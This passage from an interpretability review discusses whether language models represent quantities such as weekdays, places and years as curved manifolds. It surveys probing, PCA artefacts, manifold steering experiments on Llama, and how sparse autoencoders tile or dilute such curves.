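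The second claim is weaker because a linear probe can also read a curve by combining its waves, as it did with Haiku's character count. For the number of the weekday, the first pair of components gives the R² of 0.66 mentioned earlier, and adding the second pair raises it to 0.87. Karkada and colleagues proved that for a long sequence, doubling the number of components roughly halves the bound on the squared error. For a map, halving the bound takes four times as many components.

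A probe may reach a high R² even if the model has no map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that if a model stored only each place's country, a probe could learn each country's average coordinates and score well. They therefore held out one country at a time and measured, for each place, the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5 on this measure, and holding out the country raised the 70B model's error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe usually placed held-out countries in the right direction but not at the right position.

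Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much a place's country contributes to predicting its coordinates. Predicting the average coordinates of the true country gives an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, Llama 2 7B's predictions of latitude correlated with true latitude at only 0.35. Fixed word vectors, averaged over the words in a name, reached 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates overall. Fixed vectors trained for individual Wikipedia entries reached 0.79, compared with about 0.89 for Llama. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding doesn't establish that language models have a map, but does not conclude that they lack one.

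*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the spelling of names alone accounts for half to two-thirds of the probes' raw R² for places in the world and the US. The probes still recovered 63% to 77% of the variance that spelling left unexplained. For New York City, the scores don't show whether the probes were reading a map or clues in the names.

These results fit the view that geographic structure comes from word associations. But strong sorting by country and weak order within each country look more like clusters than the smooth surface that Karkada and colleagues derived. The surface may also not be flat, as *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that longitude appears to be non-linear in text embeddings. This might be partly because longitude, unlike latitude, wraps around the globe.

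None of these explanations yet predicts when a quantity's representation will be nearly straight. If similarity falls exponentially with distance, the formulas of Karkada and colleagues put at most about 61% of an open sequence's variance in its first component, however slow the fall, so the sequence always bends. Smooth similarity of the kind Modell and colleagues assume allows a curve arbitrarily close to straight. A calculation that subtracts coordinates, as in the network for city directions, favours straight representations. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to measure how similarity falls between very close places or dates, which the probes for space and time did not do.

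## Does the network use the curve, or is it only visible in a plot?

The link between smooth similarity and waves is also a reason to distrust the plots. If PCA turns any smoothly related items into sines and cosines, a circle of weekdays in a plot may come from PCA and be weak evidence of how the network works.

### Loops that PCA draws by itself

*Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) describes this effect for small patches of photographs. If the statistics of a signal are the same at every position, its principal components are close to sine waves, though this holds strictly only in the limit.

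Shinn described a similar effect in 2023 under the name phantom oscillations. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) explains that waves can appear in PCA even when the data contain no oscillation. Noise, smoothness across time or space, and small shifts between observations can all cause them. Typically each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more of the variance. Karkada and colleagues predicted the same pattern for months and years, so the pattern alone can't show whether a network uses the curve. *Beyond Explained Variance* (2026) warns that a two-dimensional plot can mislead even when its two components explain about 95% of the variance.

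Suppose a network represents each day of the week as its own direction, perpendicular to the other days' directions, plus a fifth of each neighbouring day's direction. The first two principal components then explain 56% of the variance and place the days on a perfect circle. But the next layer might use seven detectors, one per day, and never use the angle around the circle.

Fitting a curve through the average activation for each day of the week adds little evidence that the network uses the curve, because a smooth closed curve can pass through any seven points in any order. One could fit such a curve through the average activations for seven dog breeds, even though breeds have no natural order.

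*From Neurons to Neutrons* defends the plots for modular arithmetic, where the first two components looked unlike the patterns expected from noise and led researchers to propose a complete algorithm that others could test. For language models, the best answer to the objection would be an intervention whose result depends on following the curve. Engels and colleagues showed that a point on the weekday circle is enough to set the day, but they did not compare different paths between days.

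### A second curve in the answers

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared such routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. At layer 28, close to the end of the network, they averaged the activations at the last token over all prompts with the same answer. For example, the average for Wednesday includes both "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday".

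They reduced the activations to 64 principal components and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, that passes exactly through the averages. The curve is a closed loop for days and months, and has two ends for letters and ages.

They then fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The distance between two such lists p and q is the Hellinger distance:

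d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

The distance between two lists of probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. If one prompt gives Wednesday 0.9 and Thursday 0.1, and another gives the reverse, the distance is 0.63. Llama's outputs form a circle because it leaves some probability on the days next to its answer. If it were always certain, every pair of different days would be at distance 1 and the outputs would not form a circle.

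The table shows how strongly two measures of distance between activations correlate with distance along the output curve.

| Distance between activations | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the fitted curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| In a straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Part of this agreement comes from the method. Length along a curve adds up step by step, so if two curves pass through the same 91 ages in the same order, both lengths depend mostly on the number of steps between two ages. If every step on one curve had length 1 and the steps on the other alternated between 1 and 3, the two lengths would still correlate above 0.99, whatever the shapes of the curves. The low values for straight lines are more informative. They can arise if the activations fold back on themselves, or if all distant ages are about equally far apart.

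### Steering along the curve

The main test was causal. Let h₀ and h₁ be the average activations for two answers, u₀ and u₁ their positions along the curve, and s the function that turns a position into an activation. As t goes from 0 to 1, the two routes are

straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

The second is manifold steering. Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 activations along the curve and 50 along the straight line, put them into the model one after another, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Probability moved from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, the unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

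To measure how natural the outputs were, they took the nearest point q on the output curve for each output p and computed

−log( √(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + … )

The sum in brackets is the overlap, which is 1 when the two lists are identical. Summing this quantity over the 50 points gives what they call the energy of a route. The last two columns below show the energy converted back into a typical overlap per point.

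| Task | Energy, curved | Energy, straight | Overlap, curved | Overlap, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The straight route has about 2.8 times the energy on average, and the difference is statistically clear in every task. But for days and months, outputs on both routes stay close to the natural ones most of the time. The practical difference is larger for letters and ages.

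A calculation shows when moving along a straight line should cause a jump. Suppose the model scores each day by the dot product of the activation with that day's vector. Halfway along the line from Tuesday to Friday, each day's score is the average of its scores at the two ends.

| Arrangement of the days | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat circle | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
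| Rippled loop with five coordinates | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Seven perpendicular directions | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

On a flat circle, the straight route still passes through Wednesday and Thursday in order, though with weak scores. On the rippled loop used earlier to explain the ripples in Haiku's character count, the route skips them. It also skips them if the network has no curve and each day has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. Skipping them is therefore evidence against a flat circle, but it doesn't distinguish a rippled curve from separate directions.

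The orderly sequence along the fitted curve doesn't settle whether the network uses the curve either. The researchers made the curve pass through the average activation for Wednesday, so it isn't surprising that steering to that point produces "Wednesday". A curve fitted through seven dog breeds would give the breeds in whatever order they had been listed. The stretches between the averages are a better test, and the low energy there counts in favour of the curve. A stricter test would fit the curve without Wednesday and check whether steering along it still produced "Wednesday". Kantamneni and Tegmark did something similar for the positions of numbers, leaving out those ending in 3.

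### From the answers back to the activations

In the reverse experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a route along the output curve and searched for activations that would make the model produce it. The search started from a straight line between the two averages and could change 32 of the 64 principal components.

It ended much closer to the activation curve than it began. Its R² with the curve was 0.77 for weekdays (compared with 0.42 for straight lines), 0.75 for months (0.32), 0.78 for letters (0.23) and 0.47 for ages (0.24).

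This result is harder to attribute to the fitting, because the search didn't use the activation curve and could have found other activations in the 32 dimensions that gave the same eight probabilities. But the target route passes through the typical output for each answer, which draws the search toward activations that represent that answer. For months, letters and ages, the search also included a small penalty to keep the activations near their normal length. For ages, more than half of the variation in the path found by the search remains unexplained.

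### Arbitrary words and a toy car

Two further tasks test whether the result depends on concepts that are common in ordinary text. Park and colleagues introduced the first in 2025. Researchers assign unrelated words such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a 5 × 5 grid. The prompt is a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. As a language model reads the prompt, it learns which words can follow which, and its activations come to form the shape of the grid.

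Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a surface to these activations in Llama, using the known grid positions. Steering along the surface in one direction changed the column the model predicted but barely affected the row. Steering in a straight line again caused jumps. Distances along the surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along the corresponding surface in the outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. For a 9 × 9 grid wrapped into a cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81. The arrangement of these words exists only in the prompt, so word counts from the training data can't have produced the surface.

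They also found a second dimension to the weekdays in Llama 3.1 70B. The model became less certain when it added more days, and the averages for small and large additions formed a stack of circles, like a bent cylinder. Steering around three of these circles kept the days in order, and the probabilities were more spread out on the circles for larger additions.

The other task used a small recurrent network that predicts the next frame of a video of a car trying to escape from a valley. The activations for the left wall and for the goal on the right were close together, so straight-line distance between activations correlated at only 0.06 with distance along the output curve, compared with 0.99 for distance along the activation curve. But the researchers computed these "outputs" from the same activations, as probabilities based on each activation's distance from the average for each position.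 The video frames are better evidence, because the car moved smoothly up the hill along the curve but blurred and then jumped to the end along the straight line.

### Beliefs about a mean and a spread

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, such as 533, 460, 689. The prompt didn't state the distribution's mean or its standard deviation, which measures the spread. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one still closely matched the distribution, including both of these values.

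The activations formed one curve when the mean varied and the spread stayed fixed, and another when the spread varied and the mean stayed fixed. Similar shapes appeared in other Llama models and in the LFM and OLMo families. The researchers then steered the model from a mean of 300 toward 700 while trying to keep the standard deviation at 100. Steering along a straight line made the model's outputs far too spread out by the time the mean reached 500. Steering along a spline through the averages kept the spread much closer to 100. Someone trying to change only the model's estimate of the mean with a straight line would therefore make the model less certain too.

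The researchers also used a second method, based on linear probes instead of activation averages. They trained one probe for each of nine means, and the probes' directions turned gradually from one mean to the next. Steering along these directions in sequence also preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

When new evidence changes the mean, the model's path leaves the curve of constant spread. In one experiment, the distribution switched from a mean of 300 to 700 partway through a list. The model's mean moved quickly, but its outputs widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So a route can give "natural" outputs at every point, meaning outputs that match those for a steady list, and still not be the route the model takes when the evidence changes.

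The two curves also failed to combine by addition. Sarfati and colleagues started from the activation for mean 500 and standard deviation 100, then added the shifts for a new mean and a new standard deviation. The results did not match the real activations for those values. In the additive model of Bhalla and colleagues, mean and standard deviation would therefore have to belong to one two-dimensional manifold rather than be two separate features.

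### Learning the geometry without labels

To fit their splines, Wurgaft and colleagues had to know the correct answer to every prompt and decide whether the curve should close. For letters and ages, they also supplied the order. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, tried to remove these requirements on the same four tasks. (Featurizers whose unit is a whole subspace offer another possible way to find such structure without labels.)

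They trained a small network, the encoder, to turn each activation into a short list of numbers. The distance between two lists had to match the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs for the two prompts. This needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven days, but no labels for individual prompts. An optimiser then looks for the shortest path between two activations, counting a step as long if it changes the encoder's output a lot:

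length = Σ √( ‖J Δ‖² + ε‖Δ‖² )

Here Δ is a step along the path, J gives the encoder's response to small changes in the activation, and ε is a small constant.

The table compares this learned path with a straight line and a labelled spline. The line and the spline could change only 64 principal components, while the learned path replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation. The energies are not on the same scale as those Wurgaft and colleagues report.

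| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Energy, labelled spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Energy, learned path | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Final probability of the target, straight line or spline | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Final probability of the target, learned path | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

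The learned path moved the model further toward the target in every task and had lower energy for days and months. For letters and ages, its outputs were less natural than those of the other two routes. It passed through only 14% of the ages between two endpoints. The spline passed through 95%, which Oozeer and colleagues attribute to how the spline is constructed.

These results don't show that the learned geometry caused the improvement. Oozeer and colleagues also trained encoders within the 64 components, and none of those they tested steered the model. Replacing the whole activation may therefore matter more than the shape of the path. Steering along a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions would test this, and they list that control as a next step.

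They checked the encoder on weekdays by computing exactly how the last few layers respond to each change in the activation. The resulting paths differed from the encoder's by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. But both searches started from a straight line, so the paths would also agree if neither had moved far from it.

### Is the straight line a fair rival?

In the first two rows of the table above, both routes were limited to the same 64 components, and the spline had almost no advantage over the straight line. This seems to contradict Wurgaft and colleagues, but neither route steered the model well. For weekdays, a day was the most likely next token at fewer than 5% of the points on either route, so the comparison is weak evidence about which shape is better. It does show that the original result may not carry over easily to a different set-up.

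One possible reason is the choice of prompts. Activations from 49 weekday prompts span at most 48 dimensions, so 64 components should capture all the variation among them. Oozeer and colleagues used 1,029 paraphrased prompts, whose activations can vary along many more dimensions. They also used the instruction-tuned version of Llama.

Wurgaft and colleagues' original comparison was also uneven, because their curved route changed only the 64 components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, while their straight route replaced the whole activation. This should make little difference for weekdays and letters, which had 49 and 48 prompts. It could have widened the gap for ages, because that task had 909 prompts.

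How well straight-line steering works also depends on how sharply the activations bend. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested this on artificial surfaces with adjustable curvature. The advantage of a non-linear method grew with the curvature and the steering strength. Straight steering broke down only on strongly curved surfaces, where it pushed points far from the data. This is consistent with straight steering working for many concepts, since a gently curved feature is nearly flat over a short distance.

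### Reading a position and computing with it

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to layer 18, so Llama has already done most of the calculation by layer 28. Steering at layer 28 therefore tests how the last layers turn a stored answer into words. It doesn't show that the model calculates the answer by moving around the circle.

The evidence that a network uses a curve is stronger where researchers have found parts of the network that operate on it, such as Haiku's boundary heads and the neurons in Llama that perform addition. Researchers also tested other curves, such as GPT-2's U-shaped arrangement of numbers, and found no comparable role for them.

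Curved units also face a general objection. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that if researchers may describe a network with arbitrarily complicated units, causal tests can support degenerate explanations. Wurgaft and colleagues respond that fitting a curve to naturally occurring activations rules out some of these explanations. That restriction helps, but the researcher still chooses the labels and sometimes the order of the values.

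These choices are easy for weekdays, because everyone knows their order and the model answers with their names. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as concepts still to test. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter the user, has no agreed list of values and shows up over whole replies, so a single next-token distribution isn't enough to build the output curve.

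## What does a single-layer sparse autoencoder do with a curved feature?

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it could in principle find curved features that nobody has thought to look for. But each of its atoms is a straight direction, so no single atom can represent even a circle.

Take a circle of radius 1 in a plane, with every angle equally likely, and an SAE with n evenly spaced atoms. Suppose that only one atom may be active at a time. For a point at an angle φ from the nearest atom, the best coefficient is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin²φ. Since φ runs from −π/n to π/n, the mean squared error is

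½ − sin(2π/n) / (4π/n)

The error is about 5% of the variance with 8 atoms and about 0.3% with 32. Doubling the number of atoms cuts the error to roughly a quarter but never eliminates it.

If two atoms may be active, three atoms 120° apart can reconstruct every point exactly, because each point lies between two neighbouring atoms and is a positive combination of them. (A one-pass ReLU encoder needs a fourth atom, as in the earlier example with atoms pointing up, down, left and right.) Curvature therefore doesn't prevent reconstruction. Shi and colleagues argue more generally that a finer approximation may need more atoms, but curvature alone doesn't imply an error that remains however large the dictionary gets.

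However, the three atoms incur a larger L1 penalty for points that lie between them. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the coefficients, which is 1 for a point on an atom and 2 for a point midway between two atoms, where both coefficients are 1.

| Atoms on the circle | Error with one active atom | Average sum of coefficients, two active atoms and no error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 1.65 |
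| 4 | 18% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 1.01 |
| 32 | 0.3% | 1.003 |

Both columns fall as the number of atoms grows. So an SAE can rebuild a curve with a few atoms, but training for sparsity favors cutting the curve into many pieces. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* when they trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of atoms, each active on its own short arc.

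Networks may also cut curves into pieces themselves. In some vision models, researchers had found about ten neurons that each respond to curved edges in one range of orientations, although a sine and a cosine would be enough to store the orientation. In a note that Anthropic published in May 2023, Chris Olah and Josh Batson built a toy model to ask why. They placed many features at equal distances around a circle, and for each example picked a random angle θ and strength m. A feature at angle φ then had the value

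m · cos((φ − θ)/ℓ)

if φ was close enough to θ for the cosine to be positive, and zero otherwise. The length scale ℓ set how many neighbouring features were present together. Olah and Batson trained a small autoencoder to compress these features, varied ℓ, and described the outcome as "emergent discretization", in which a continuous feature breaks up into discrete units. They called the results extremely preliminary and suspected that the pieces at the smallest length scale came from failed optimisation. Still, if a network really stores orientation in ten units, an SAE with ten atoms for it is describing the network correctly.

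### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, the SAE uses the same small group of atoms for every point. These atoms span the flat subspace that contains the manifold, and there are no more of them than the subspace has dimensions. In shattering, each atom covers its own region, and the regions hardly overlap. For example, 32 atoms could each cover a different arc of the circle above. In dilution, several atoms are active on each point and their regions overlap heavily, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

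Capture, shattering and dilution can all give a low reconstruction error, but they differ in how easy the atoms are to interpret. Capture gives two or three directions that can be plotted against each other. Shattering gives a list of detectors, such as one for each day. Dilution gives many partly redundant atoms, with no simple rule for what each one does.

Bhalla and colleagues also prove that capture follows under certain conditions. Suppose the manifold lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions, and the dictionary contains k atoms that span exactly this subspace. Suppose also that no two atoms in the dictionary overlap by more than μ, meaning that their dot product is at most μ in size, with

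μ < 1/(2k − 1)

If the SAE rebuilds every point on the manifold with error at most ε, an idealised decoder can rebuild the manifold from those k atoms alone, with error at most a constant times ε.

These conditions are strict. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is ⅓, while for a curve in six dimensions, like the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it is 1/11. If eight atoms are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring atoms have a dot product of 0.71, so any dictionary that has already tiled the circle fails the condition. The theorem therefore describes a good dictionary but gives no reason to expect training to find one.

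The idealised decoder also differs from a real encoder in that it searches for each code, as classical sparse coding does, and may use negative coefficients. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so two perpendicular atoms can reconstruct only a quarter of a circle centred on zero.

To test the framework on data with known structure, the researchers built 48 manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed each one in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million of these points, allowing between 3 and 25 active atoms per point.

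For each manifold, they selected the atoms whose directions best explained it, set the rest of the code to zero, and measured how much of the manifold the remaining atoms reconstructed. Capture was best with about four active atoms. With fewer, unrelated groups of atoms shared each manifold, and with many more, redundant atoms were active on every point, causing dilution.

The best setting is surprisingly low. Spanning four random manifolds takes about ten atoms on average, since a circle needs two dimensions, a sphere three and so on, so the SAEs that captured manifolds best could not have captured all four at once. The benchmark is also probably less crowded than a language model. Its 48 subspaces need about 126 dimensions in total, so they would just fit into the space without superposition, although their random placement makes them overlap.

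### The encoder decides the shape of the pieces

How an SAE cuts up a manifold depends on where its atoms can be active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out these regions for the common SAE designs. A ReLU or JumpReLU atom is active when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates exceeds a threshold, so its active region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such an atom can single out a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, only the k atoms with the largest pre-activations are active, so the regions are wedges that spread out from the origin. This design suits concepts that differ in angle. Because k is the same for every input, it also assumes that every concept needs the same number of dimensions.

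On a circle of weekdays, a straight line can cut off an arc around Tuesday, so a ReLU atom can detect Tuesday. But no ReLU atom in that plane can detect weekdays in general, because an input that mentions no weekday would sit at the circle's centre, and any half-plane that contains the whole circle also contains its centre. A separate direction for "some weekday is present" would solve this problem, and the cone-shaped clusters in GPT-2 suggest that it has such a direction.

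Hindupur and colleagues tested the two assumptions separately. First they trained SAEs on clusters of points in a plane, some far from zero and some near it. A straight line could separate each far cluster from the other points, but not the near clusters. They scored atoms by F1, which is 1 when an atom is active on exactly the points of one cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU atoms reached an F1 of 1 for a far cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for a near one.

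In the second test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other designs could use more atoms for higher-dimensional clusters.

Similar differences appeared when the researchers trained SAEs on a small transformer that had learned an artificial grammar, and on DINOv2, a vision model. They also designed SpaDE, an alternative that assigns nonnegative coefficients, which add up to 1, according to how close an activation is to a set of landmark points. In the plane, its best atoms scored 1 for both the near and the far cluster. It also had the most specific atoms for parts of speech and for image classes.

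Most of these tests used concepts that exclude each other, such as noun and verb, but a language model's activation usually combines many concepts. Bhalla and colleagues show that this is a serious problem for landmarks. If the activation for "mardi" in a French text is the sum of a weekday and a language, the nearest landmark must represent "Tuesday in French". Seven days in two languages then need 14 landmarks, while an SAE that adds its atoms needs only nine atoms, and the gap widens with each added concept. They prove that when two manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces and the second stays away from zero, landmarks that cover the combinations can't lie close to the first manifold. On Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the more common designs.

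### Dilution in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. They used dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 atoms and training data from 500 million tokens of text. They looked for nine concepts, including colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays, years and the formality of a sentence. For most of these, they recorded activations on a simple template, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside".

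They repeated the benchmark's test, choosing the most useful atoms for each concept one at a time. If an SAE had captured a manifold, the share of variance explained would stop rising once the number of atoms reached the dimension of the manifold's subspace. Averaged over concepts and SAE designs, it kept rising well past that point. This means the SAEs had diluted the manifolds rather than captured them, though an average doesn't rule out capture in individual cases.

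The atoms for years illustrate dilution. For each SAE, the researchers plotted the activity of the ten most important atoms against the year. Many curves rose and fell smoothly over a limited range of years, and neighbouring ranges overlapped. Most SAEs also had some atoms that followed the year's last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

An atom for years ending in 5 covers points from separate parts of the curve, such as 1905 and 1995, which are at the same angle on a helix that makes one turn every ten years. Ten atoms for the last digit and ten for the decade are enough to identify any year in a century, whereas giving each year its own atom would take a hundred. But these atoms are harder to interpret, because someone who looks at only one might conclude that the model has a feature for the digit 5 and not notice that it's part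 of how the model represents years.

For weekdays, the researchers sampled points throughout the space around the manifold and coloured each point by its most active atom. The regions were wedges in the TopK SAEs and had flat boundaries in the L1 SAEs, as Hindupur and colleagues had predicted. The encoder therefore accounts for at least part of how these SAEs divide up the week.

### Can one curve use up a dictionary?

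If a larger SAE can always lower its loss by cutting a common manifold more finely, it may do this instead of learning new features. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of allocation. Feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of inputs and receives nᵢ atoms, and the SAE minimises

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where Lᵢ(n) is the loss on feature i when it has n atoms. This assumes that the features lie in perpendicular subspaces and share no atoms.

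With one active atom, adding a 33rd atom for the circle lowers the error by about 0.0002 on inputs where the circle is present. If the circle is present on 10% of inputs, the average gain is 0.00002. Learning a new one-dimensional feature of the same size gives the same average gain if the feature appears on one input in 50,000. A rarer feature of that size reduces the error by less, so the autoencoder learns it only after adding the circle's 33rd atom.

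Adding more atoms to represent a circle soon stops being worthwhile, but a sparse autoencoder can use far more atoms on a feature with more dimensions. Halving the spacing between neighbouring atoms takes twice as many atoms on a one-dimensional curve, four times as many on a two-dimensional surface, and 64 times as many in six dimensions.

Michaud and colleagues describe the competition with two numbers. Let the frequency of the i-th most common feature be proportional to i^−(1+α), and let the loss on a feature with n atoms be proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to the size N of the dictionary. If β is smaller, it grows only as

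N^((1+β)/(1+α))

so a shrinking share of the atoms goes to new features. A single manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation with α = 0.5, in which the most common feature was a manifold with a very small β and all the others were ordinary directions, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features.

The researchers could not determine whether real SAEs are in this position, because the answer depends on the shape of the manifolds. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the SAEs fitted at least 10,000 atoms onto a single sphere before the loss levelled off. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped after about two atoms per dimension, apparently one for each direction along each axis, which is close to capture.

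Real features often vary in strength, as the weekday cones do, so Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against the worry. The Llama results seem to weaken that argument, since SAEs that behaved this way would not have diluted the manifolds there. The researchers also say ripples might change the outcome.

Their estimate of α is also doubtful. They put it between 0.5 and 0.7, based on how quickly atoms become rarer in two Gemma Scope SAEs. But the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, should equal −(1 + α) in their own formula, which would make α negative. They also caution that atom frequencies may not match feature frequencies, partly because tiling itself would distort them.

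A more direct sign of fine tiling would be many atoms that point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such atoms in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In some of these SAEs, 10 to 100 atoms had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE where they checked whether those neighbours were active, they never were, so they weren't tiles. This test can't detect coarse tiling, because a circle needs at least 26 evenly spaced atoms before neighbours are that similar. For an older vision network, many more atoms had near copies, but these could be duplicates rather than tiles, since the L1 penalty does little to discourage duplicates.

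### What the reconstruction error can tell us

SAEs leave part of every activation unexplained, and some of this part might be structure that a sum of directions can't describe. Researchers call the unexplained part dark matter, though Shi and colleagues warn that the name covers several different quantities. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the error vector, the activation minus its reconstruction, in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The best linear map from the activation to the error predicted about half of the error's variance (15% to 72% across SAEs). The paper calls the rest non-linear error.

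In the middle layers of the Gemma models, larger dictionaries reduced the linear part, but the non-linear part stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active atoms didn't change. In other layers, the non-linear part fell a little as dictionaries grew.

An SAE's error on a curved feature can be linear or non-linear, so "non-linear error" shouldn't be equated with "curved features". If an SAE has no atoms for a circle, the error contains the circle's whole contribution, which a linear map predicts perfectly, so it counts as linear error. If the SAE covers the circle with eight atoms, one active at a time, the best linear map predicts only about 5% of the remaining error, so almost all of it counts as non-linear. With 32 atoms, the error nearly disappears. Coarse tiling could therefore account for some of the non-linear error, but it is hard to explain non-linear error that stays constant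 as SAEs grow this way unless the larger SAEs use their extra atoms for other features.

Several tests suggest that the non-linear part of the error doesn't consist mainly of ordinary directions that a larger SAE would learn. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one Gemma SAE. The SAE trained on the non-linear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its atoms scored about five percentage points lower on an automated measure of interpretability. Both differences are small. They also replaced the encoder with a search for a better code. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the non-linear part, so poor encoding is unlikely to be its main source.

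How much of an SAE's error is non-linear also depends on its training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 9B SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, but that a larger share of this error was non-linear.

If half of the error is non-linear, an SAE that explains 85% of the variance leaves about 7.5% of the total variance as non-linear error. This figure doesn't measure how much of the network is curved, because much of the curved structure can lie in the part that an SAE reconstructs well. The Llama SAEs, for example, reconstructed most of the variance and still diluted the manifolds.

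### What follows for people who use the atoms

Bhalla and colleagues argue that tiling explains three familiar complaints about SAEs.

Two SAEs trained on the same activations learn different atoms. On the circle, rotating all eight atoms by 10° doesn't change the error, so training doesn't favor one set over another.

Steering with a single atom is also unreliable. If we start at a point on the circle and add an atom 135° away, no strength takes us to the atom's position on the circle. With strength 1, we cover only half the angle and end up at 77% of the radius. With strength 3, we are still 17° short of the target and at 2.4 times the radius.

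Finally, automatic labels can mislead because the examples that activate a tile may not show which quantity it helps to measure, as T-Tech found with the atoms for character counts.

The geometry could plausibly explain all three complaints, but Bhalla and colleagues didn't test how much of each it accounts for. Tiling can't explain why atoms for concepts that are single directions would change between training runs.

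They point out in defence of SAEs that a code that rebuilds the activations well must still contain the manifold, but so do the raw activations, so this alone is no reason to use an SAE. More usefully, they also compared different SAEs, matching their atoms as closely as they could. The atoms' directions agreed poorly, as did their activity on random text, but the patterns of activity on points from one manifold agreed strongly. Different SAEs thus divide up a manifold differently but preserve much the same arrangement of its points.

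Recovering a curved feature from a sparse autoencoder requires finding which atoms represent it together. Earlier searches clustered atoms by cosine similarity and found a group for the days of the week in GPT-2. Bhalla and colleagues argue that cosine similarity is unreliable for this, because the atoms that span a captured manifold can be perpendicular, and atoms on opposite sides of a shattered circle point in opposite directions.

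They group atoms by when they are active instead, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 if atom i is active on an input and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

where the first sum runs over pairs of atoms. The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how the activity of two atoms depends on each other once all the other atoms are known. If there were only two atoms and both h values were zero, a coupling of 1 would make them about seven times as likely to match (both active or both inactive) as to differ.

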